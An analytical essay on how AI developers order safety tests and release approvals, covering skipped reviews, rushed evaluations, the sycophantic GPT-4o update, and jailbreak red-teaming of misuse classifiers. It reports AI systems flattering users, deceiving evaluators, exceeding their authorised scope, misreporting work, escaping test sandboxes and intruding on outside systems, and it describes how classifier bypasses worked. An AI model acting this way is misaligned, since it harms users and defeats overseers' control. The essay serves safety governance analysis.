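The reply is convincing when results are missing. Suppose a quarter of test results arrive after the launch date and the developer releases those models anyway. Testing then finds only 60% of flaws in time, and the risk of shipping one rises from 1% to 2%, even if every finding that does arrive in time stops the release. A lapse rule removes this problem. It is also easy to apply, because everybody can agree on whether a result has arrived.

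Bad results are harder to define. The developer has to decide beforehand which score ends the approval, and many important findings aren't scores. A red-teamer may report that a model gave worrying advice twice in 300 attempts. Even Anthropic's own specialists found the results of its chemical and biological tests of Mythos Preview hard to interpret. A lapse rule with a numerical limit might not have applied in either case, and the decision would then have returned to people who had already approved the release.

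The same people may also be able to renew an approval that has lapsed. They still face the same launch date and contracts, so stopping the release would be as disruptive as before. Suppose 60% of findings are clear enough to trigger the lapse, and approvers refuse to renew nine times out of ten. For the remaining 40%, they stop the release half the time. *q* is then 74%, and the chance of shipping a flaw is about 2%. With the same tests but no lapse rule, *q* is 50% and the chance is 3%. In this invented case, the rule removes about half of the risk that early permission added.

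False alarms could weaken the rule further. Suppose the tests wrongly raise an alarm about 10% of sound models. Since 95% of models are sound, false alarms would end the approval of 9.5% of all models, while real flaws would end the approval of only 4%, so about seven in ten lapsed approvals would be due to false alarms. Approvers who notice this over time may start renewing approvals without much thought, even when the flaw is real.

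One possible remedy is to have someone else decide on renewal. A 2022 replication of Staw's study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT classes the outcome as mixed. Another popular remedy is to hold decision-makers accountable. FORRT's record for *Deescalation strategies*, a study of ways to reduce commitment to losing projects, lists one attempt to replicate the study's accountability result, which failed even though the researchers kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible.

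The financial argument is a better reason to use a different decision-maker. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch budget may give less weight to the cost of cancelling. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described a board committee with authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. A committee like this could keep *q* high if it learns about a late result before the launch and is willing to delay the release.

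### Comparing the rules

The table applies the formula to four possible rules, using a 5% chance of a serious flaw and the same invented values of *d* and *q* as above. The calculation generously assumes that every finding stops the release when permission comes after the results.

| Rule | *d* | *q* | Chance of shipping the flaw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results, then permission | 80% | 100% | 1% | Reviewers may defer to a passing score |
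| Blind judgement, then results, then permission | 85% | 100% | 0.75% | Reviewers may cling to their first opinion |
| Provisional sign-off with automatic lapse | 80% | 74% | 2% | Unclear findings don't end the approval, and approvers can renew it |
| Provisional sign-off without a lapse | 80% | 50% | 3% | Someone has to withdraw the approval |

Blind judgement is safer only if reviewers notice flaws that the tests miss; otherwise, the first two rules carry the same risk. It could be riskier if reviewers who have committed to an opinion then resist bad results. The radiology study suggests that the effect would be small in either direction, so a developer could reasonably choose the simpler rule of waiting for the results. Under either rule, permission to release the model should come last.

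Published procedures mostly follow that simpler rule. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, every covered model goes through automated evaluations before deployment. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group also assesses a separate report on safeguards before leadership decides.

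This order protects *q*, but it makes the human investigation depend on the automated scores. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The group can still ask for a deep dive for more evidence, but if it trusts an incorrect low score, the experts who might have found the error may never examine the model. Having some red-teamers start before the scores are in would reduce that danger without requiring anyone to approve the release early.

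OpenAI has since applied the principle of evidence before permission at an earlier stage, by conducting safety reviews before internal deployment. Its proposed safety cases would extend the principle to training.

At Anthropic, the specialists' findings on Mythos Preview also came before the safety officer's conclusion, and a leadership review ended the 24-hour hold on internal use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google DeepMind combines automated evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialist teams. Its governance bodies approve a safety case, which implies they see the evidence before deciding. As the companies describe them, none of these procedures has approvers record an opinion before they see the scores.

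OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to a lapse rule. The company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. When it accepts a risk, it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. For the approval to lapse automatically, OpenAI would have to end it whenever one of those conditions occurred. The framework includes the conditions as part of the written justification, so somebody still has to notice when one occurs and act on it. Software that cancels outdated approvals could do this only for conditions that a computer can check.

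## How approvals fall out of order

Making permission the last step before release protects nobody if the developer skips the earlier steps. A *sequencing error* happens when a developer takes a step before doing the check that should come first, or skips that check entirely.

Nearly all the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, sometimes together with its investor Microsoft. Former employees, former board members and witnesses in a lawsuit have publicly described OpenAI's internal reviews, and the company has published a detailed account of one of its own mistakes. Competitors whose staff keep quiet could make just as many of these errors without anyone outside finding out.

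### A review is skipped

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the search engine Bing, so the two companies had to agree on who checks what. Microsoft (2023) described the intended order in a paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Certain levels of capability trigger a review before a model's first release or its first use in a product. Staff record how they found, measured and reduced risks. A joint Deployment Safety Board then reviews the model, and Microsoft separately reviews the product that contains it. Customers should get the product only after both reviews. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

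Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, gave a different account of how GPT-4 first reached the public in a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he was told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the safety board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the product more widely.

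Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

The denial was plausible at the time. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and complaints from India didn't prove which model was behind the chatbot. Microsoft told Semafor in early 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have come across the Bing chatbot months before a New York Times columnist published his disturbing conversation with it.

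Microsoft has since changed its account. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it. Microsoft later confirmed that the model it tested on Bing in India was GPT-4, Madhyamam reports. The claims about the missing approval and the board's reaction still rest on the accounts of people at OpenAI and on the magazine's documents.

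None of these accounts fully explains how Microsoft missed a review it had helped design. Its staff may have thought of the Indian trial as an experiment and the review as something for a launch. But the companies' rule also covered use in a product, and members of the public were typing questions into Bing. A team can skip a check that applies only to a "release", even in good faith, by calling the same step a "test".

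The companies' arrangement also gave Microsoft the practical power to proceed. Microsoft was already running the model in its search engine, so it needed nothing further from the board. OpenAI could object, but that would have little effect because Microsoft controlled the servers.

Skipping the review also wasted evidence, because reports of strange behaviour from one country could have delayed the wider launch or led to changes before it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that people had "kind of completely ignored" the incident. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft said only in general terms that it was still learning from and refining the joint process.

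### Leaders hear of an approval that nobody gave

The result of a review may also fail to reach the people who rely on it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

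According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner requested documentation, which showed that the most controversial features lacked approval. The discrepancy doesn't establish whether Altman misled the board deliberately or had the facts wrong. Either way, the board could have approved or tolerated a release because it believed the features had already passed a safety check. Giving the board a copy of the committee's decision would have prevented this with almost no effort.

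Similar allegations emerged during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side had hired. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer isn't evidence that the incident happened. Murati's testimony is stronger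 evidence because she was describing a conversation she had taken part in.

Schizer is right that a good outcome doesn't excuse a missing review. In the earlier example, where 5% of models had a serious flaw, a developer that skipped every review would still release a model without one 19 times out of 20. After skipping several reviews without harm, staff might conclude that the review was a formality, even though they would have learned very little about the next model.

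### The launch date comes first

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The intended order was for the Safety Advisory Group to see the test results and advise the company's leaders, who would then decide on the launch.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date first, and testers had to finish before it, according to three people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Washington Post in July 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal). The company invited employees to a launch party in San Francisco before testing had begun. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had nine days, though the difference may only reflect how its sources counted.

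The launch date was a bigger problem than the party because it determined how long testers had to find a flaw and how long the advisory group had to consider it. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI defended the tests but admitted that the schedule had been poor. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. An anonymous representative of the preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed".

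The representative also said that the team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It arranged for human evaluators to stand by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These preparations removed some of the delay in organising a test, but evaluators still had only a week to follow up anything unexpected.

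In April, the team had also agreed on a fallback with Murati and other leaders. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because it made acting on a late finding less expensive. In the earlier invented example, a late test suggested an expected loss of $10 million, but a delay would have cost $20 million, so the executives released the model. If they could instead have launched an older version on the same day, losing $3 million in sales because customers like it less, they would have had a financial reason to act on the finding.

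However, a fallback helps only if testers find the flaw. It raises *q*, the chance that a finding stops the release, but a rushed week may lower *d*, the chance that testers find the flaw. A fallback also doesn't help if the older version has the same flaw, such as giving the same dangerous advice.

The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. There is some evidence that the problem went beyond one launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. He left about three months before the GPT-4o launch, so he was probably referring to earlier products.

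After the launch, the preparedness representative said the team was rethinking its whole approach, and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving evaluators just days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

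### An update passes under lighter rules

Developers also change models after release, and these changes often go through fewer checks than a new model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

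The best source is OpenAI's own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers often tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for launch. The evaluation included automated tests, safety tests and "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talked to the model. If the results were good, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions, before releasing it generally.

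OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only when a model might be at the frontier of capability. It red-teamed only frontier models and products that introduced new risks. Ordinary updates therefore got a lighter review. The safety tests that could block an update focused mostly on harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. The company had some tests for hallucination and deception but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

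The company had no deployment test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. The company's mistake was releasing the model without a check it already had reason to want.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
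| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | The company publishes its detailed post-mortem |

Several changes in training probably contributed. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may like an answer because it agrees with them, so this reward can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

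Suppose the main signal has a weight of 6 and all the others together have a weight of 4, so the main signal makes up 60% of the total. Adding one new signal with a weight of 1 reduces its share to about 55%, and adding three such signals reduces it to about 46%. An engineer who tested each new signal separately would always see the main one keep its majority, but it would lose that majority in the combined model.

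When OpenAI evaluated the combined model, some of its expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The automated tests and users' reactions in the A/B test looked good, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call".

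In the previous section's terms, human judgement had raised *d*, since the testers had noticed something the automated tests had missed. But *q* was low because their unease wasn't enough to stop the release. Asking the testers to record their opinion earlier wouldn't have helped, because they had formed an opinion of their own and the company gave it less weight than the numbers.

The A/B test also wasn't fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. If flattery earns more approval, training will encourage it, and the extra approval will then look like success in the test. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely but wouldn't have corrected this problem.

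Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have blocked the launch over its testers' unease, because its post-mortem doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, blocking a launch each time would have stopped many harmless improvements. Treating their unease as a reason for one more test would have been less disruptive. Staff could have given the old and new versions a few hundred questions in which a user proposes a bad idea, and compared how often each agreed.

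Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected further explanations from two OpenAI employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company hadn't used enough nuance in incorporating users' feedback. If McLaughlin was right, part of the fault lay in the system message rather than the trained model. A developer can change a system message within minutes, but the change can affect as many people as retraining does, so it needs a check too.

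ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short release was serious. Restoring the old version couldn't undo decisions that people had made after talking to the new one. OpenAI admitted that it had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons not to release a model, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. Staff were also adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and some future updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It now promised to announce even small changes and explain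 their known limitations.

These changes are sensible, but even if OpenAI weighs testers' impressions as promised, someone must still decide how much unease should hold back a release. The company would also have to apply the rule when a popular update was ready for release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a worse experience with an update that July. After a system update and an effort to make its chatbot Grok "less politically correct", the chatbot posted hateful messages, including antisemitic ones. xAI took Grok offline, deleted some of the posts and changed its system prompts, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* recounts. How xAI had reviewed the change beforehand is unclear, so this may have been a missing check or a failed one.

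### The approved version is not the released one

A developer can run every check before release but run some of them on the wrong version of the model. The intended order is to finish the model, test it and release it unchanged. In practice, developers start slow tests before training ends, and the model then changes. Outsiders usually learn about this from the developers' system cards.

According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of the model for deception and advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic made further changes and released a later snapshot, so Apollo's findings may overstate how deceptive the released model was. Testing early gave Anthropic time to make repairs, but someone then has to check that they worked in the version people will use.

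For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, by contrast, the slow human trials used an earlier snapshot, so a good result could have made the final model look safer than it was. Anthropic relied on the two versions' matching scores on automated tests to apply the trial results to the final model.

Matching scores can show that a model's general knowledge of biology hasn't changed much, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has no rare new fault. Suppose further training introduces a dangerous answer that appears, on average, once in 200 relevant attempts. An automated test that makes 100 such attempts would miss the fault about 61% of the time, and a test that asked about other subjects would always miss it.

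Anthropic also acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card that it discovered oversights late in the evaluation. Disclosing this was useful because readers would otherwise have had little reason to suspect the oversights. The late discovery also shows that a developer can follow its planned order and still learn near the end that an earlier step was inadequate. With the launch date close, the developer then has to either repeat the step or take the quicker option of explaining why the remaining evidence is good enough.

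Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public, which limited how many people a mistake could affect, but its own staff had already been using early versions for weeks.

The GPT-4o fallback of 2024 would have avoided this type of error. A developer that finds a fault just before launch is generally safer releasing an old version with known results than a new version with a promising repair.

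The version that customers use includes more than the model, so Microsoft's intended order includes a product review after the joint board's review of the model. For Bing's chatbot, Microsoft listed filters, instructions to the model and a limit on exchanges per conversation as safeguards. Removing the limit would let conversations drift further without changing the model's weights. An approval of the weights would still match the released file, but the product would no longer meet the conditions behind that approval.

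### Two launches that stopped

Developers sometimes delay a release for safety tests after announcing it. On 12 July 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was delaying a model whose weights it had planned to publish the following week. He said the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. PhoneArena reports that it was the model's second delay that summer.

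This delay worked as a gate because Altman made the release depend on further tests and didn't set a new date. OpenAI had already told developers to expect the model, so it accepted some embarrassment by postponing it. It published the weights as gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, about three and a half weeks after Altman's post. The length of the delay doesn't show what the additional tests found or whether they changed the model.

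Publishing the weights probably made caution more attractive. Three months earlier, OpenAI had been able to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not have withdrawn published weights. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $1 million of damage per day. If the developer can withdraw the model after three days, the expected loss is $60,000. If copies remain in use for a year, it is $7.3 million. A delay that costs $1 million is worthwhile only in the second case, and only if the extra tests would find the flaw.

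GPT-6.1 Astra is a more surprising case because OpenAI could have released it as a hosted model and withdrawn it later. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would hold the model back, as the Wall Street Journal first reported. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

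Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A user who asks an AI agent to fix a program will often welcome that persistence, but the agent may also look for a way around a password when it should stop and ask.

The decision resembles the one OpenAI faced in April 2025. Both models had a quality users were likely to appreciate and a behavioral flaw, but this time the company stopped. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to block launches over deception and unreliability, and misreporting completed work is close to both. The new rule may have contributed to the decision, but the company didn't publicly credit it, and there were other reasons for caution.

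One reason was that OpenAI's agents had recently caused real incidents. During the summer, models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models only a week before the Astra decision. It had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. After these incidents, releasing a model that tended to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend.

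The timing also makes OpenAI's motives difficult to judge. Altman was due to speak at the company's annual developer conference the next day, an obvious occasion to promote a new model, so holding it back had a commercial cost. But a visible act of restraint may also have been useful, because AI executives were about to meet President Trump in Washington, and politicians and the public were pressing them to show that they could control their products. Jain's reported remarks don't include test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better one.

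Internal tests produced an unfavourable result before the launch, and OpenAI acted on it. In its November post, the company still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back.

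## Misuse classifiers as a condition of release

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A well-behaved model may also have to wait if its misuse classifier isn't good enough. Doubts about Anthropic's classifiers delayed or interrupted public access to its new models twice in 2026. In June, a US government order led the company to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release. In November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved.

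### What a classifier reads

A misuse classifier can examine the model's internal activity as well as the user's request and the model's answer. A small classifier that examines internal activity is called a *probe*. Anthropic included one in the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5. The probe's initial classification of a conversation counts towards the decision to block it.

To train the system, Anthropic collected conversations in which a model helped with forbidden cyber tasks. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, then repeatedly added new attacks produced by automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it thinks they are what makes widespread abuse possible.

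The developer also has to choose a threshold, the classifier score at which the system blocks a conversation. A lower threshold stops more misuse but blocks more legitimate users. This choice is difficult in cybersecurity because an attacker and a defender may both ask a model to find flaws in a program.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks though it believes they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only this harmless material. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

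According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cautious tuning let the company release the model both safely and quickly, and it planned to reduce false alarms afterwards. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When they did so in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. False alarms were less annoying because the user got a weaker answer instead of none.

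Anthropic checked before launch that the classifiers stopped attackers, and left much of the work on wrongly blocked users until later. This order is sensible because the company can apologise to those users and fix the filter after launch.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, involves serious misuse. Suppose also that the developer can choose between two classifier thresholds.

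| | Ordinary threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations missed | 1% | 0.2% |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 0.5% | 3% |
| Dangerous conversations missed per day | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless conversations blocked per day | About 50,000 | About 300,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The cautious threshold stops eight additional dangerous conversations a day but also blocks 250,000 additional harmless ones. If each wrong block wastes 10 cents' worth of a user's time, the total is $25,000 a day. The extra caution is worthwhile if the eight dangerous conversations would have caused an average of more than about $3,100 of damage each. A serious cyberattack easily causes that much damage, but a clumsy phishing email probably doesn't.

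Miss rates also understate the risk, because attackers try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a miss rate of 0.2%, the chance is 18%. Closing the account after five attempts reduces these figures to about 5% and 1%, so account monitoring may reduce the risk as much as a better classifier, at least until the attacker opens another account.

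If someone publishes a reliable way to bypass a misuse classifier, the classifier's miss rate for everyone who uses the bypass could jump from 1% to nearly 100%. A developer can't predict this from ordinary traffic, so it has to pay people to attack the classifier.

### Attacking the classifier before launch

The easiest test is to give the model dangerous tasks without disguising them. Anthropic did this with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns.

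Red-teamers make the test harder by trying to hide what they are doing. When an attack fails, it may be unclear whether the classifier worked or the model couldn't do the task. Anthropic reduced this uncertainty by mostly using tasks that its older models could usually complete. It also distinguished task-specific jailbreaks from *universal* ones, which unlock most or all dangerous cyber tasks at once.

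| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% with Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least 10 days | A working attack on a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
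| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single dangerous questions, then some multi-step tasks |

The private bounty's result is less reassuring than it looks because participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it completed some tasks. If the bounty's 2,000 submissions had been independent and typical of real attacks, they would have ruled out a success rate above about 0.15% per attempt, with 95% confidence.

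The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced the most worrying result. Within hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After two more days, they had extended it to some longer tasks, though they couldn't reliably complete a whole one. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

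Another outside partner had found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. Both results can be right, because a classifier trained on known attacks should do well against published techniques, while the institute's experts could develop their own.

Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The safeguards had already failed to meet this standard before launch if it covers answers to single questions, but had met it so far if it covers only universal jailbreaks. A developer that wants to make such a standard a condition of release should decide beforehand which of these it covers.

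### A late change to the model

Much of the testing was on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. In the public bounty, Anthropic used the same classifier but trained a separate probe on Opus 4.8, because a probe is fitted to the internal patterns of one model. The company acknowledges that the two defences were similar but not identical.

If engineers retrain a model shortly before launch, a probe that worked on the old version may miss attacks on the new one. A classifier that reads only text depends less on the model, but it also needs retesting.

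Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Changing the defences shortly before release may therefore defeat known attacks for a while, but the developer also loses some of its evidence about how strong the defences are.

The safest order is to finish the model, freeze it, and then attack the model and classifier together. If there isn't time for another round of expert attacks, engineers can replay the attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds, but this won't reveal new weaknesses.

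Putting this test last also exposes it to the deadline problem described earlier, because a developer that leaves two days for it will learn only what experts can do in that time.

### Results with and without safeguards

Retesting matters more as models improve, because each harmful request a classifier misses can do more damage. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, succeeded in 88.4%.

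Anthropic didn't report a separate Firefox score for Fable 5. The model's classifiers consistently triggered on cyber tests and the work went to Opus 4.8, so the company treated the two models' cyber abilities as nearly identical. But the result without safeguards shows that a complete bypass could make an attacker's success rate ten times as high, a risk that the result with safeguards doesn't reflect.

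Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what could happen if someone bypasses them or steals the model's weights, while tests with safeguards show whether they work. Their review for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, found that most companies reported only one kind of result.

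In their case study of four models, a knowledge test alone would have made OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous. Both answered 70–75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. But when the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of requests, but they scored lower on chemistry knowledge, at 55% and 45%. An attacker who bypassed their safeguards would therefore have gained less. Because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, they used questions mild enough to avoid refusals. They also chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily, so the study demonstrates the method but doesn't establish how dangerous the four models were.

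In the gating order, tests without safeguards should come first, because they tell the developer how strong the classifier needs to be.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

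The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the directive was the administration's first order requiring an AI company to restrict a model.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Sexton (2026) says in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the warning went to officials who hadn't been involved in the earlier safety evaluations.

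The government's reasons are hard to assess. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Sexton adds that the administration never explained its decision, even after lifting the restrictions. Most of what is known about the technical dispute therefore comes from Anthropic, the target of the order.

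Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It found in later tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

The Center for AI Safety countered that the government had a plausible security reason to intervene if users could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards. Only those safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for public release.

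That argument depends on how much a bypass unlocks. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass didn't unlock the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The UK institute's jailbreak was a better reason for concern because it had begun to work on longer attacks. The institute found it before release and Anthropic disclosed it on launch day, but it seems to have had less influence than Amazon's narrower finding after release.

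Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

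Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the standoff to a single filter aimed at one technique. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* instead emphasises Anthropic's security commitments, which included earlier government access to important new models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks. The commitments probably did more than the filter for future releases, since blocking one technique doesn't prevent others.

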